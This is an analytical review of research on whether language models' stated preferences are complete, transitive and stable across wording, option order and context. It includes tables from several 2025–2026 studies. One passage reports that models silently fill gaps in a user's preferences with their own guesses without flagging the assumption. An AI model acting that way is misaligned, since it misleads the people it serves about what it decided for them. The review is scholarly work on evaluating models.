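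Their other evidence is that utilities fitted to the average of both orders predict unseen choices much better than utilities fitted to one order. But averaging would also help if the models had weak preferences that position bias was hiding. Suppose an agent would pick B 73% of the time if position had no effect, but coming first multiplies an option's odds by about 20. The agent then picks B 98% of the time when B comes first and 12% when it comes second. The average of 55% looks close to indifference, even though the underlying preference is fairly strong.

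### Gaps without cycles and cycles without gaps

Transitivity does not imply completeness. An agent might rank ten health outcomes from best to worst, and rank ten artworks in the same way, but have no view on whether any health outcome is better than any artwork. Its preferences are transitive because every chain of preferences stays within one list. They are incomplete because 100 of the 190 possible pairs contain one item from each list.

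Nor does completeness imply transitivity, as the agent with a firm cycle in the first section shows.

Forced choices can make incomplete preferences look intransitive. Suppose the health-and-art agent tosses a coin whenever it must choose between a cure and a painting. An experimenter who takes an even split as indifference will conclude that the agent is indifferent between a painting and a cure for migraine, and between the same painting and a cure for hay fever, yet strictly prefers one cure to the other. These inferred preferences violate transitivity, and the agent fails the majority test. The agent's actual preferences are transitive, and the apparent failure comes from treating missing preferences as indifference.

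### Decisiveness, cycles and utility in 23 models

Several later studies respond to the 2025 experiments of Mazeika and colleagues. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's or a 10% fall in global poverty. They asked 18 open-source and five proprietary models which of two outcomes they would prefer, and told them to answer only "A" or "B". In most experiments they asked each question ten times at temperature 1, and they always combined the answers from both orders of the options.

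There are 124,750 pairs of 500 outcomes, and asking about all of them would be expensive. The researchers began with a random selection, then added pairs whose outcomes looked close in utility and had so far appeared in few comparisons.

The first of their three measures was confidence, or how strongly a model favoured one option on average across variations of the same comparison. Confidence rose with the models' scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam that they used to measure capability. They treated confidence as a proxy for completeness, but cautioned that the preferences might still be "merely random arrangements".

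The second was the probability that a randomly chosen triple of outcomes forms a cycle. It fell sharply in more capable models, to below 1% in the largest. This largely answers the caution about random arrangements, because an agent that settled every pair with one coin toss and stuck to the result would have perfect confidence, but about a quarter of its triples would be cycles.

The third was how well a utility function predicts choices that the researchers had left out when fitting it. They used a Thurstonian model, in which an option's utility varies around a mean μ with variance σ²:

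p(A,B) = Φ((μ<sub>A</sub> − μ<sub>B</sub>) / √(σ<sub>A</sub>² + σ<sub>B</sub>²))

Φ converts the scaled difference into a probability, with Φ(0) equal to one half. The option with the higher mean is always the more likely choice, so the fitted majority relation cannot contain a cycle. Prediction accuracy improved steadily with model scale. The larger models' internal activations also predicted the utilities, which suggests that the rankings are more than a by-product of the fitting method.

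The first two trends are partly the same trend. If an agent follows one ranking with the same probability p on every pair, and answers each pair once, its answers on any three options form a cycle with probability p(1 − p). This is 25% for an agent that answers at random (p = 0.5), 9% at p = 0.9 and just under 1% at p = 0.99. An agent can therefore reduce its cycles by becoming more decisive, without changing its ranking.

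Neither trend shows whether an agent's preferences have gaps, because agents with and without complete preferences can score almost the same on both measures. The health-and-art agent, whose preferences are incomplete, is certain about 90 pairs and evenly split on 100, so its average confidence is 0.74. A noisy agent that ranks all 20 options and follows its ranking 74% of the time on every pair has complete preferences and the same average confidence. Single-answer triples are cyclic 20% of the time for the health-and-art agent and 19% for the noisy agent.

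The utility fit separates the noisy agent from the health-and-art agent. With enough answers per pair, a utility function could predict almost all of the noisy agent's majority choices. For the health-and-art agent, it could predict the 90 pairs within the lists but only about half of the mixed pairs, for an accuracy of about 74%. But cycles might also cause a poor fit, so an experimenter would still need to add a small bonus to confirm the gap.

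### Three measures with the same name

Buchanan and Foster define completeness as the probability that a model's next token is one of the listed labels. Most of their models scored above 0.96, but Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.758, so it put about a quarter of its probability on something other than "A" or "B". The same model scored a perfect 1.000 on transitivity.

This measures willingness to answer in the required format. A model can lose points for reasons unrelated to uncertainty, such as a tendency to put an asterisk before the label. Buchanan and Foster mention such formatting characters and say that their result holds when they vary the prompt. The score also depends on temperature, and blocking all tokens except the labels raises it to exactly 1. Neither changing the temperature nor blocking tokens enables the model to compare options that it could not compare before.

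Tak and colleagues use a test that is closer to the completeness axiom. They ask each question in both orders and allow the answer "Indifferent". For example, a model may have to choose between $100 today and $105 tomorrow. It violates completeness if it says it can't decide or if its answer depends on the order. The test therefore combines completeness with one form of invariance.

The next table applies the three measures to five agents. Confidence here is the share of valid answers that go to the more popular option, averaged over all pairs. In the last column, a consistent "Indifferent" counts as a pass because the completeness axiom allows indifference.

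| Agent | Complete? | Average confidence (Mazeika and colleagues) | Probability of a listed label (Buchanan and Foster) | Consistent in both orders (Tak and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a firm ranking but starts a quarter of its answers with an asterisk | Yes | 1.00 | 0.75 | 100% |
| Always takes the first option | No | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Is indifferent between all options, and takes the first if it can't say so | Yes | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |
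| Ranks health and art separately; for mixed pairs, says "Indifferent" if allowed and otherwise tosses a coin | No | 0.74 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Has a fixed, arbitrary answer for every pair | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |

No other column matches the "Complete?" column. An indifferent agent scores lower on average confidence, although the completeness axiom allows indifference. An agent that ignores the options can still score perfectly on the probability of giving a listed label. The third measure cannot detect a missing preference if the agent reports it as indifference, which the prompt encourages by offering no other neutral answer.

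That problem arises in practice. Tak and colleagues print the reasoning of Qwen3 8B, a small Alibaba model, on the choice between $100 today and $105 tomorrow. The text covers what the $100 could earn if invested, mentions that the question gives no interest rate, and goes back and forth at length before the final answer, "Indifferent". The reasoning is about missing information and never concludes that the two sums are equally good. On a choice between $20 and $30, the reasoning settles on "Indifferent" because the model cannot actually receive money, but the final answer is "B", the $30.

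### Reasoning improves the scores

Tak and colleagues also tested the other three axioms of expected utility theory. For transitivity, they asked about every pair from a set of three options, such as telling a lie that saves a life, telling a truth that leads to a death, and staying silent with the same result. For continuity, they offered a choice between $20 for certain and a gamble that paid either $30 or $10, and raised the chance of winning $30 from 0% to 100% in steps of five points. A model passes if its choice switches only once. For independence, they mixed the same third lottery into both options and checked whether the preference stayed the same.

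Across several model families and sizes, models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than those that answered directly. Prompts or internal adjustments that induced emotions such as fear and anger modestly lowered scores on the axioms, and stronger adjustments lowered them more.

Reasoning may help partly by improving the models' arithmetic. In the continuity and independence tests, the researchers told the models to maximise their monetary gain. A model that follows this instruction only has to calculate that the gamble is worth $20 on average when the chance of $30 is 50%. Such a test can reveal mistakes in pursuing a given goal, but it is weak evidence about whether the model has preferences of its own. The completeness and transitivity tests did not always specify a goal, so they are better evidence on that question.

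Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, found a similar benefit with a test that improves one option step by step. They took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' set and wrote three better and three worse versions of each, making seven-step ladders. They kept 100 ladders on which another model, GPT-5.5, reliably agreed with the intended order, and compared every step with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each. A model passes for a given ladder and fixed statement if its probability of choosing the ladder's option never falls as that option improves.

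| Model | Passes without reasoning | Passes with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

All three models did better with reasoning, though the reasoning condition used a different prompt, which may account for some of the difference. The middle-sized model did best in both columns. This result counts against a simple rule that larger models are more coherent, though the sample is only three models from one family.

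Ajayi and colleagues describe a failure as intransitivity, because the model prefers the improved option to the original and the original to the fixed statement, but not the improved option to the fixed statement. Many failures could be milder, since a fall from 0.80 to 0.75 counts as a failure even though the model still prefers the ladder's option on both steps. Such a fall violates strong stochastic transitivity but leaves the majority relation unchanged.

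The test also doesn't detect gaps. An agent that always takes the first option chooses the ladder's option half the time at every step, and it passes because its probability of choosing that option never falls. Detecting a gap would require looking for curves that stay flat near one half for several steps and rise later.

### What changes when models may decline

A more direct approach is to offer a neutral answer. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, did this to retest Mazeika and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o values lives differently depending on the country. They had GPT-4o compare 11 countries in pairs, using one scale with a neutral midpoint and one without. GPT-4o chose "No preference" every time the midpoint was available, but again favoured some countries over others when it was not.

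Khan and colleagues conclude that the model values all the lives equally when it is allowed to answer "No preference". But an agent with a gap in its preferences would also give that answer, as would a model whose training discourages it from ranking nationalities. Varying the number of lives would help separate these explanations, since an agent that values the lives equally should save 11 people from either country over 10 from the other. If the forced answers consistently favour some countries, the model has a leaning that doesn't show when "No preference" is an option.

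*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract. The models could choose one of two neutral answers, "Equal Preference" and "Depends". They gave neutral answers at least 48.2% of the time, and some models gave no other kind of answer.

Distinguishing the two answers is useful, but "Depends" doesn't necessarily indicate incomplete preferences. Someone with complete preferences over specific outcomes could still say that truthfulness matters more in some situations and privacy in others, because the question leaves out the details they would need to choose.

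Leaving out the neutral answers made the remaining ones better predictors of the models' forced choices in concrete dilemmas. In Llama 3.1 405B, for instance, the correlation between the stated ranking of values and the ranking implied by those choices rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. This suggests that many forced answers to the abstract questions had little to do with how the models choose in concrete cases. When Mahajan and colleagues allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because too few firm choices remained to build a ranking.

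Offering a neutral answer can also cause errors. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave four models other people's preferences and asked questions that these preferences did not always settle. For example, if someone prefers a to b and c to d, we can't tell which of a and d they prefer. These questions have known correct answers, unlike questions about a model's own preferences.

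The models did much worse when the correct answer was that nobody could tell. Adding the option "there is not enough information to decide" improved results on some tasks. On one task it helped Gemini 2.5 Pro recognise unanswerable questions, but it led Claude 4.5 Sonnet to choose that option even when the answer did follow. GPT-5.2 and OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B made a similar mistake without the extra option. They stopped searching too early and declared items incomparable when a chain of stated preferences connected them. A neutral answer can therefore result from an unfinished search rather than a gap in the preferences.

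### Is completeness a virtue?

A doctor may have to choose between a treatment that lets a patient live longer and one that leaves the patient in less pain. She might reasonably have no preference between them, and still have none if the first treatment added one more day. This gap in her preferences arises because the two benefits are hard to measure on one scale, and more careful thought may not remove it.

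The usual reply is that she has to treat the patient, and whatever she does will favour one benefit over the other, so she may as well rank the benefits and apply the ranking consistently. If she doesn't, similar patients could get different treatments for no reason. A series of arbitrary choices can also leave an agent worse off than it needed to be, though whether this must happen depends on the trading rule.

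The reply shows that she needs a way to choose, but it doesn't have to be a preference. She could ask the patient, follow the hospital's convention or toss a coin, and none of these rules requires her to change her decision over a dollar's difference in cost. The first two also avoid arbitrary differences in how similar patients are treated.

Ajayi and colleagues defend coherence by arguing that we can trust an agent only if its choices in one situation help us predict its choices in another. This is a good argument against erratic choices, but a weaker one for completeness. A doctor who always consults the patient about hard trade-offs is predictable even though her own preferences are incomplete. An agent with a fixed, arbitrary answer for every pair of options has complete preferences, but knowing some of its answers doesn't help anyone predict the rest.

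An agent that acts on someone's behalf can do harm by filling gaps in that person's stated preferences. Hosseini and colleagues asked four models to compare bundles of goods that a person's stated ranking left incomparable. All four almost always favoured the bundle with the best single item, even when it contained only that item and the other bundle contained 20, and they rarely mentioned that this was an assumption. A person who preferred the 20 items would get the wrong bundle and usually wouldn't be told that the model had guessed.

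## Consistent rankings that change with wording, order or context

An agent can have a complete and transitive ranking and still fail the invariance criterion. Suppose an agent ranks the concert (A) first, the play (B) second and the football match (C) third when it reads them on a printed list, but ranks them C, B, A when a friend reads the same list aloud. Neither ranking has cycles or preferential gaps, and both are unchanged a year later. But the agent's preference between any two options depends on whether it sees or hears them. If it also refuses every trade, it can't be exploited, so it meets every criterion except invariance.

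Mixing the two frames can produce a cycle. If "A or B?" and "B or C?" are in print and the friend reads out "A or C?", the agent picks A over B, B over C and C over A. Two of the eight ways to assign frames to the three questions produce cycles, so choosing frames at random makes 25% of triples cyclic. This is the same rate as answering by coin flip, even though this agent's answers never vary within a frame.

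An agent that always takes the first option has no ranking of the tickets at all, but it can seem to have one:

| Questions, in the order listed | Answers | What the answers look like |
|---|---|---|
| (A,B), (B,C), (A,C) | A, B, A | The ranking A, B, C |
| (A,B), (B,C), (C,A) | A, B, C | A cycle |

The only difference is the order of the options in the third question. If the experimenter randomises the order, 25% of triples will be cyclic.

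Real models fall between this agent and one that ignores position. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports 27 runs in which models chose between pairs of texts. Depending on the run, position decided 8% to 84% of the items, with a median of 40%. Position effects can also look like a preference. Llama 3.1 70B picked its own product descriptions only 63% of the time, so it seemed to favour its own writing less than it favoured other models' writing. Among items where it gave the same answer in both orders, it picked its own 83% of the time, and the difference between its own and other models' writing almost disappeared.

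### Twelve models choosing portfolios

Buchanan and Foster designed their investment experiment to separate a model's ranking from its response to presentation. They described each portfolio by its expected annual return, from 2% to 18%, and its standard deviation (how widely the return may vary), from 10% to 55%. The models answered with a single label and no reasoning. They scored the answers on six indices, each from 0 to 1. Five appeared in earlier sections: completeness (the model answers with a listed label), transitivity, continuity, reflexivity (it treats two identical portfolios alike) and independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA (adding a third, inferior portfolio doesn't change the relative odds of choosing the other two). The sixth, monotonicity, is the share of questions in which the model favours a portfolio with both a higher return and a lower risk.

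Reflexivity tests invariance directly. IIA tests a closely related property, because adding the third portfolio changes the list but not the two original options.

For most of the indices, the researchers first removed the effect of position. Suppose portfolio X has label A and portfolio Y has label B. The log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) of answering "A" are then v + α, where v is the model's preference for X over Y and α is its bias toward the first position. Swapping the portfolios changes the log-odds to −v + α, so half the difference between the two values is v.

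The agent from the previous section picks an option 98% of the time when it comes first and 12% when it comes second. Its log-odds for whichever option comes first are about 4 in one order and 2 in the other, so v is 1. Buchanan and Foster's correction therefore recovers a preference that averaging the choices would hide, but that preference rarely determines what the agent chooses.

All 12 models scored 1.000 on monotonicity and continuity. The table gives the other four indices and an estimate called scale, which the next part explains.

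| Model | Completeness | Reflexivity | Transitivity | IIA | Scale (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 | 0.632 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 1.000 | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 | 0.311 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 | 1.482 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 1.000 | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 | 0.098 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.996 | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 | 0.249 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.902 | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 | 0.039 |
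| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.758 | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 | 0.162 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.970 | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 | 0.393 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.964 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 | 0.284 |
| GPT-4o | 0.998 | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 | 0.488 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 | 1.044 |

Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B have almost the same transitivity score (1.000 and 0.994) but very different reflexivity scores (0.000 and 0.836). Buchanan and Foster's text gives 0.957 as the lowest transitivity score, but their table lists 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku. The Anthropic and OpenAI scores are based on 20 to 50 answers per question rather than on token scores, so sampling noise on close pairs may explain some of Haiku's cycles.

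The researchers also changed the wording for the seven open-weight models, and one of them, Ministral 3 8B, comes close to the agent with two rankings. They fitted each model's choices with a utility function, V = μ − β(σ² + μ²), where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β is a penalty for risk. For Ministral 3 8B, β was 0.0114 when full sentences described the portfolios and 0.0043 when a compact table gave the same numbers.

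For example, one portfolio might have a return of 8% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another 18% and 35%. According to the fitted functions, Ministral would pick the safer one 64% of the time after reading the sentences, and the riskier one 61% of the time after reading the table. Its transitivity score was 0.994 with the sentences and 0.893 with the table. The model's ranking is therefore largely consistent within each format but differs between the two.

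### Why noisier models look more invariant

The reflexivity index is 1 minus the difference between the probabilities of the two labels, after setting aside any other answers. If g is the gap between the labels' scores and τ is the temperature, the index works out as:

reflexivity = 2 / (1 + exp(|g|/τ))

With a gap of 1, a change in temperature alone has a large effect:

| Temperature | Probability of the favoured label | Reflexivity |
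|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.76 |

The model favours the same label for the same reason in all three rows, and the noise hides this bias without removing it. Any model would score close to 1 at a very high temperature, and any model with the slightest bias would score close to 0 at a temperature near zero. Temperature doesn't affect the transitivity index when researchers read the token scores, because the index depends only on which option is more likely. Noise can therefore raise one column of the results without changing the other.

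Buchanan and Foster used a temperature of 1 throughout, but the models still differ in how strongly utility affects their choices. The scale κ measures this by converting a difference in utility into log-odds. An advantage of one point of utility, roughly one percentage point of return, multiplies the odds of choosing a portfolio by exp(κ). With that advantage, Gemma 4 would pick the better portfolio 81% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B only 51%. According to its fitted utility function, Llama 3.1 8B would choose even the best of the 170 portfolios over the worst only about 82% of the time.

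Llama's reflexivity score of 0.836 corresponds to a log-odds gap of about 0.33 between the labels, which is small in itself but large compared with the model's response to money. At a temperature of 0.1, the same gap would give a score of 0.07, slightly below Ministral's score at a temperature of 1.

A fairer comparison asks how much return would offset the pull of position. For the open-weight models, Buchanan and Foster estimated the average position effect α on questions with a real trade-off between risk and return. Dividing it by κ converts it into points of utility:

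| Model | Reflexivity | Position effect in log-odds | Position effect in points of utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.17 | 4.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.797 | 0.72 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.269 | 0.59 | 3.6 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.088 | 0.38 | 3.9 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.014 | 0.30 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.001 | 1.38 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.000 | 0.57 | 0.4 |

(The table ignores the direction of the effect. Gemma 4 favours the second position, the others the first.)

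The model with the best reflexivity score has the largest position effect in points of utility, and the model with the worst score has the smallest. The same two models remain at the extremes with a random selection of questions, though Llama 3.1 8B's lead is then narrow. The figures for the models in between are less reliable, and for Qwen 3 8B even the direction of the effect depends on which questions are selected.

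Gemma 4 does have a strong bias when the portfolios are identical. Its score rounds to 0.0000, which implies a gap of at least 10.6, far above its average of 0.57 on real trade-offs. It may be using position to break ties, as Mazeika and colleagues suggested for GPT-4o. Even here, we can't tell from the two scores which model is more biased relative to its response to money, because the gap is worth at least 7 points of utility for Gemma 4 and about 8.6 for Llama 3.1 8B.

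The IIA index uses the same formula, but replaces g with the change in log-odds when the third portfolio is added. Buchanan and Foster trained three copies of Llama 3.1 8B to follow the same utility function at scales of 1, 2 and 4. As the scale increased, the IIA index fell from 0.948 to 0.857 and then to 0.496. Multiplying every change in log-odds by four could lower the index from 0.948 to about 0.79 at worst, so at least 0.29 of the fall reflects greater sensitivity to the third portfolio.

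A high reflexivity score can come from training as well as from noise. The three copies all scored above 0.99 because the training rewarded equal treatment of identical portfolios.

### When position decides the choice

A better measure of position bias is how often it determines the answer. Buchanan and Foster counted the pairs in which a model picked the same position in both orders, and so chose a different portfolio each time. They did this for three kinds of question, using the seven open-weight models.

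| Type of question | Choices decided by position |
|---|---|
| One portfolio has a higher return and a lower risk | 0% |
| One has a higher return, the other a lower risk | 14% |
| The fitted utility function rates them equal | 42% |

These results contradict the researchers' statement in their main text that models show position bias only when the portfolios are identical. When the choice involved a real trade-off, the order of the portfolios determined which one the client would get in about one case in seven. Gemma 4 had the lowest rate on such questions, at 4.4%, despite its reflexivity score of zero. Llama 3.1 8B's rate was 14.4%.

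The pattern also helps explain why position bias can seem solved on exams. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the correct answer to every question of the MMLU exam in the same position, and tested each of the four positions in turn. Without worked examples or reasoning, the accuracy of Qwen3 1.7B varied by 15.3 percentage points between positions, and that of GPT-5.2 by 3.6. Asking Qwen3 235B to think step by step reduced its variation from 12.1 points to 2.7. Position had almost no effect on models trained to reason at length. An exam question resembles a choice with one clearly better portfolio, where a capable model has a strong reason to pick one answer and position has little influence.

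Reasoning had a different effect on the portfolio choices. When Buchanan and Foster asked four small models to explain their reasoning before answering, the position effect grew in all four. For Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 0.17 to 2.63 in log-odds. An increase in scale does not fully account for this change, because the effect also grew from 4.5 to 14.4 points of utility. The researchers suggest that the models may be rationalising a choice that position has already influenced. The results may not apply to larger models or to those trained to reason.

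A model can be sensitive to the order of the options on one question but not on another. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) offered Qwen3 4B a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. Without a deadline, its preference was the same whichever option came first. The researchers then added a deadline of one to five years, which only the smaller sum could meet. With the deadline, the model chose the larger sum about half the time, mostly because of the order of the options, not uncertainty.

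### How position bias turns into cycles

Mazeika and colleagues found fewer cycles in more capable models after averaging over both orders of the options. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis with 20 models that had to carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, the models picked which of two questions to answer, with most questions taken from Quora. In another, they picked between work assignments from GDPval, a collection of tasks from 44 occupations.

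The researchers randomised the order of the options and counted cycles in the raw choices. They measured position bias in Elo points, where a 400-point advantage corresponds to odds of 10 to 1. On the Quora questions, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first option by 483 points, or odds of about 16 to 1 when the two options are otherwise equal.

A bias of this size can produce many cycles even if the model has a consistent ranking. With three options spaced 200 points apart, a model that follows the Bradley–Terry formula and has no position bias gives cyclic answers 10.5% of the time. If the ranking and underlying noise stay the same but the model has a position bias of 483 points and each pair is shown in random order, this rises to 22.8%, close to the 25% expected from coin flips.

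On the Quora questions, more capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 across the 20 models. Wang and colleagues then removed the models with a position bias of at least 200 points. A 200-point bias makes a model pick the option in one position 76% of the time when the two options are equal.

| | Models left | Correlation between capability and cycles | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
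| Quora questions | 14 | −0.60 | 0.02 |
| GDPval tasks | 13 | −0.25 | 0.42 |

The Quora trend mostly remains, though the rank correlation is weaker, at −0.43 (p = 0.13). The GDPval trend may have come largely from position bias in weak models. But with only 13 models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of −0.25 runs from about −0.70 to 0.35, so the data are also compatible with a strong trend.

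On the Quora questions, the exclusion also removed six of the nine models that didn't reason before answering and none of the 11 that could. Models that could reason had an average bias of 94 points on these questions, compared with 230 for the others. The effects of capability, reasoning and position bias are therefore hard to separate in this sample.

Wang and colleagues prefer the results from all 20 models. They argue that a cycle is incoherent whether it comes from position bias or from an inconsistent utility function. They are right that both are failures, and both affect anyone who relies on the model's raw answers, but their causes and remedies differ. Asking in both orders can reveal a ranking that position bias hid, but it won't remove a cycle that exists in each order. Counting both as intransitivity also makes a model's score depend on how the experimenter arranges the questions,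 as it does for the agent that always takes the first option.

Position bias can also change with the task. Claude 4.6 Sonnet favoured the second option by 284 points on the Quora questions and the first option by 196 points on the GDPval tasks. A correction estimated on one set of questions could therefore increase the bias on another.

### One question in five settings

Models in use encounter larger changes than those in wording and order. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same choices between two options in different contexts. The models chose as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or with no writing task (the "neutral context"). They could reason for up to 768 tokens before choosing, and every pair of options appeared in both orders. The experiments produced over 1.2 million choices.

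In the first experiment, models compared 15 countries on six traits. Four were subjective, such as which country has "better vibes". The other two were which country is more democratic and which has the higher life expectancy. The five contexts form ten pairs, so each model had 60 combinations of trait and context pair. For each combination, the researchers tested whether the model's choices differed between the two contexts, using only answers that were the same in both orders.

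In the second experiment, the models compared 50 outcomes, such as preventing a death, receiving money or stopping an AI's shutdown. The researchers fitted utilities separately in each context, with "no change" set to zero, and calculated exchange rates between outcomes. For example, if preventing a death has a utility of 4 and receiving $1 million has a utility of 2, the exchange rate is 2. If the utilities in another context are 5 and 1, the rate is 5, which is 2.5 times as high.

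| Model | Country tests with a significant difference (of 60) | Significant rank changes among outcomes | Average rank change (places) | Median shift in exchange rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 12% | 2.7 | 1.69× |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22 | 17% | 1.5 | 2.15× |
| Qwen3 30B | 21 | 29% | 3.0 | 2.33× |
| Mistral Small 4 | 20 | 18% | 2.9 | 2.49× |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 33 | 33% | 2.6 | 3.68× |

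Across the five models, 37% of the country tests were significant, when chance alone would produce about 5%. As a control, the researchers paraphrased the questions and varied the temperature for Llama 3.3 70B. Paraphrasing produced significant differences in 10% of tests and temperature in 5%, compared with 37% for context in the same model. This is good evidence that context matters more than small changes in wording, at least for that model.

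Claude has the most statistically significant differences and Llama 3.1 8B the fewest, and Trhlik and colleagues also suggest that more capable models are more sensitive to context. But the gap may reflect how noisy each model's answers are, because a statistical test detects a change more easily when answers are less noisy. Across the 50 outcomes in the table, the average rank change is almost the same for Claude (2.6 places) and Llama (2.7), but 33% of Claude's changes are significant and only 12% of Llama's. Counting significant results can therefore make a noisy model look invariant, much as a high temperature does with the reflexivity index. Noise could also have inflated Llama's average rank change, so these figures don't prove that the two models are equally sensitive.

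The exchange rates do support the suggestion, because the shift is more than twice as large for Claude as for Llama 3.1 8B. The five medians, which compare the highest and lowest rates across all five contexts, average 2.47. The typical shift between any two contexts is smaller, at 1.55. Ratios also become unstable when the second outcome's utility is close to zero. For Mistral, one pair in 20 shifted by a factor of more than 155, which reflects division by small numbers more than the model's values.

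The broad rankings hardly changed. The average correlation between two contexts' rankings of the 50 outcomes was 0.96, so a model that ranks saving a life above receiving money in one context nearly always does so in another. Most changes were among similar outcomes, but some were important. In school essays, Claude ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in vlog scripts and for none in the other three contexts.

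Trhlik and colleagues fitted one ranking per context, and these rankings can't contain cycles. Their results therefore show that the best-fitting ranking changes with context, but not that the choices within each context are transitive. Buchanan and Foster's test covers a narrower set of choices, but it measures both whether the ranking changes with wording and whether the choices within each wording are transitive.

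The neutral context, which leaves out the task, is itself a frame, so it doesn't reveal a model's true ranking either. All five models ranked countries of the Global North higher in the neutral context than they did on average across contexts. In the outcome experiment, only the Reddit context differed more from the others than the neutral context did. Earlier studies of model preferences mostly used the neutral context.

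### When context is a relevant reason

A change in ranking violates invariance only if the options stay the same. Someone who recommends a concert to a colleague and a football match to a cousin isn't being inconsistent, because the recommendations are for different people. Similarly, a model that picks a country for a vlog may be choosing what suits the vlog's audience, so picking a different country for a news article could be a sensible answer to a different question.

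This defence can excuse too much. We could treat a ticket on a printed list and the same ticket read aloud as two separate options. The agent at the start of this section would then never face the same pair in two frames, so neither it nor any other agent could fail invariance. To rule this out, we need to ask whether the change of context affects how good the options are for the person the choice serves, or what that person is asking for.

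By this standard, position bias is a fault in nearly every case. The order of a list can carry information if its author puts the best option first, but not if an experimenter swaps the same two portfolios. Ministral's change in risk attitude is also a fault, because the sentences and the table contained the same numbers. Changes in answers about life expectancy are faults too, because life expectancy doesn't depend on who is writing about it. Claude's answers on that trait differed significantly in six of the ten pairs of contexts.

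Moral choices are harder to judge. People's judgements also change when a story gains new details. In a survey reported in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), participants favoured breaking a rule about 57% of the time in the original dilemmas. Adding details about consequences, emotions or relationships increased this share in each case, and relationships increased it most, by about 12 percentage points. A detail about consequences can be a good reason to change one's mind, and many people think a close relationship can be too. But a detail isn't relevant just because people respond to it, and the survey asked for immediate intuitions rather than considered views.

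The contexts in Trhlik and colleagues' study add no such details. The death the model could prevent is the same whether it is writing an essay or a vlog. If the choice expresses the model's own priorities, changing it with the context is a fault. But the model may instead be guessing what a teacher or an audience would want to read, and Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two explanations. A further experiment could keep the writing task but tell the model that its choice will take effect regardless of what it writes. If the differences between contexts disappeared, they probably came from guesses about the reader. If they remained, the writing task would be influencing a decision it should not affect.

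## Stability across runs and over time

Two agents, each choosing among the concert (A), the play (B) and the football match (C), show how noisy answers differ from changed preferences.

The wavering agent picks A over B with probability 0.7, B over C with probability 0.7, and A over C with probability 0.8. These probabilities are the same in every frame and every month. In every frame, the reversing agent always follows the ranking A, B, C in January and C, B, A in February.

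| | Wavering agent | Reversing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs on the same day agree on A or B | 58% | 100% |
| A January run and a February run agree on A or B | 58% | 0% |
| Majority ranking in January | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Majority ranking in February | A, B, C | C, B, A |

The wavering agent's choices aren't repeatable and the reversing agent's aren't stable over time, but in any one month each agent has a transitive majority relation that ranks every pair and is the same in every frame. An experimenter who spread the three questions over both months could still record a cycle from the reversing agent, just as mixing frames can produce one.

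### Separating noise from change

Let the probability of picking A over B be p in January and q in February. Two January runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two February runs with probability 2q(1 − q). A January run and a February run disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the two same-month figures from this leaves:

excess disagreement between months = (p − q)²

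The noise cancels, so the excess is 0 for the wavering agent and 1 for the reversing agent. Measuring the excess requires at least two runs in each month. Detecting a small change requires many pairs of runs, because a move from 0.7 to 0.6 raises disagreement only from 0.45 to 0.46.

A language model with fixed weights, settings and prompts has essentially the same choice probabilities every day. A chatbot's answers drift only if something changes, such as the developer's hidden instructions, the web search results or the model the product uses. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) looked for such drift in five chatbot configurations, using the same chat pages as ordinary users. Each chatbot scored the long-term effects of 40 actions by US presidents on a scale from −5 to +5, twice a day for 30 days.

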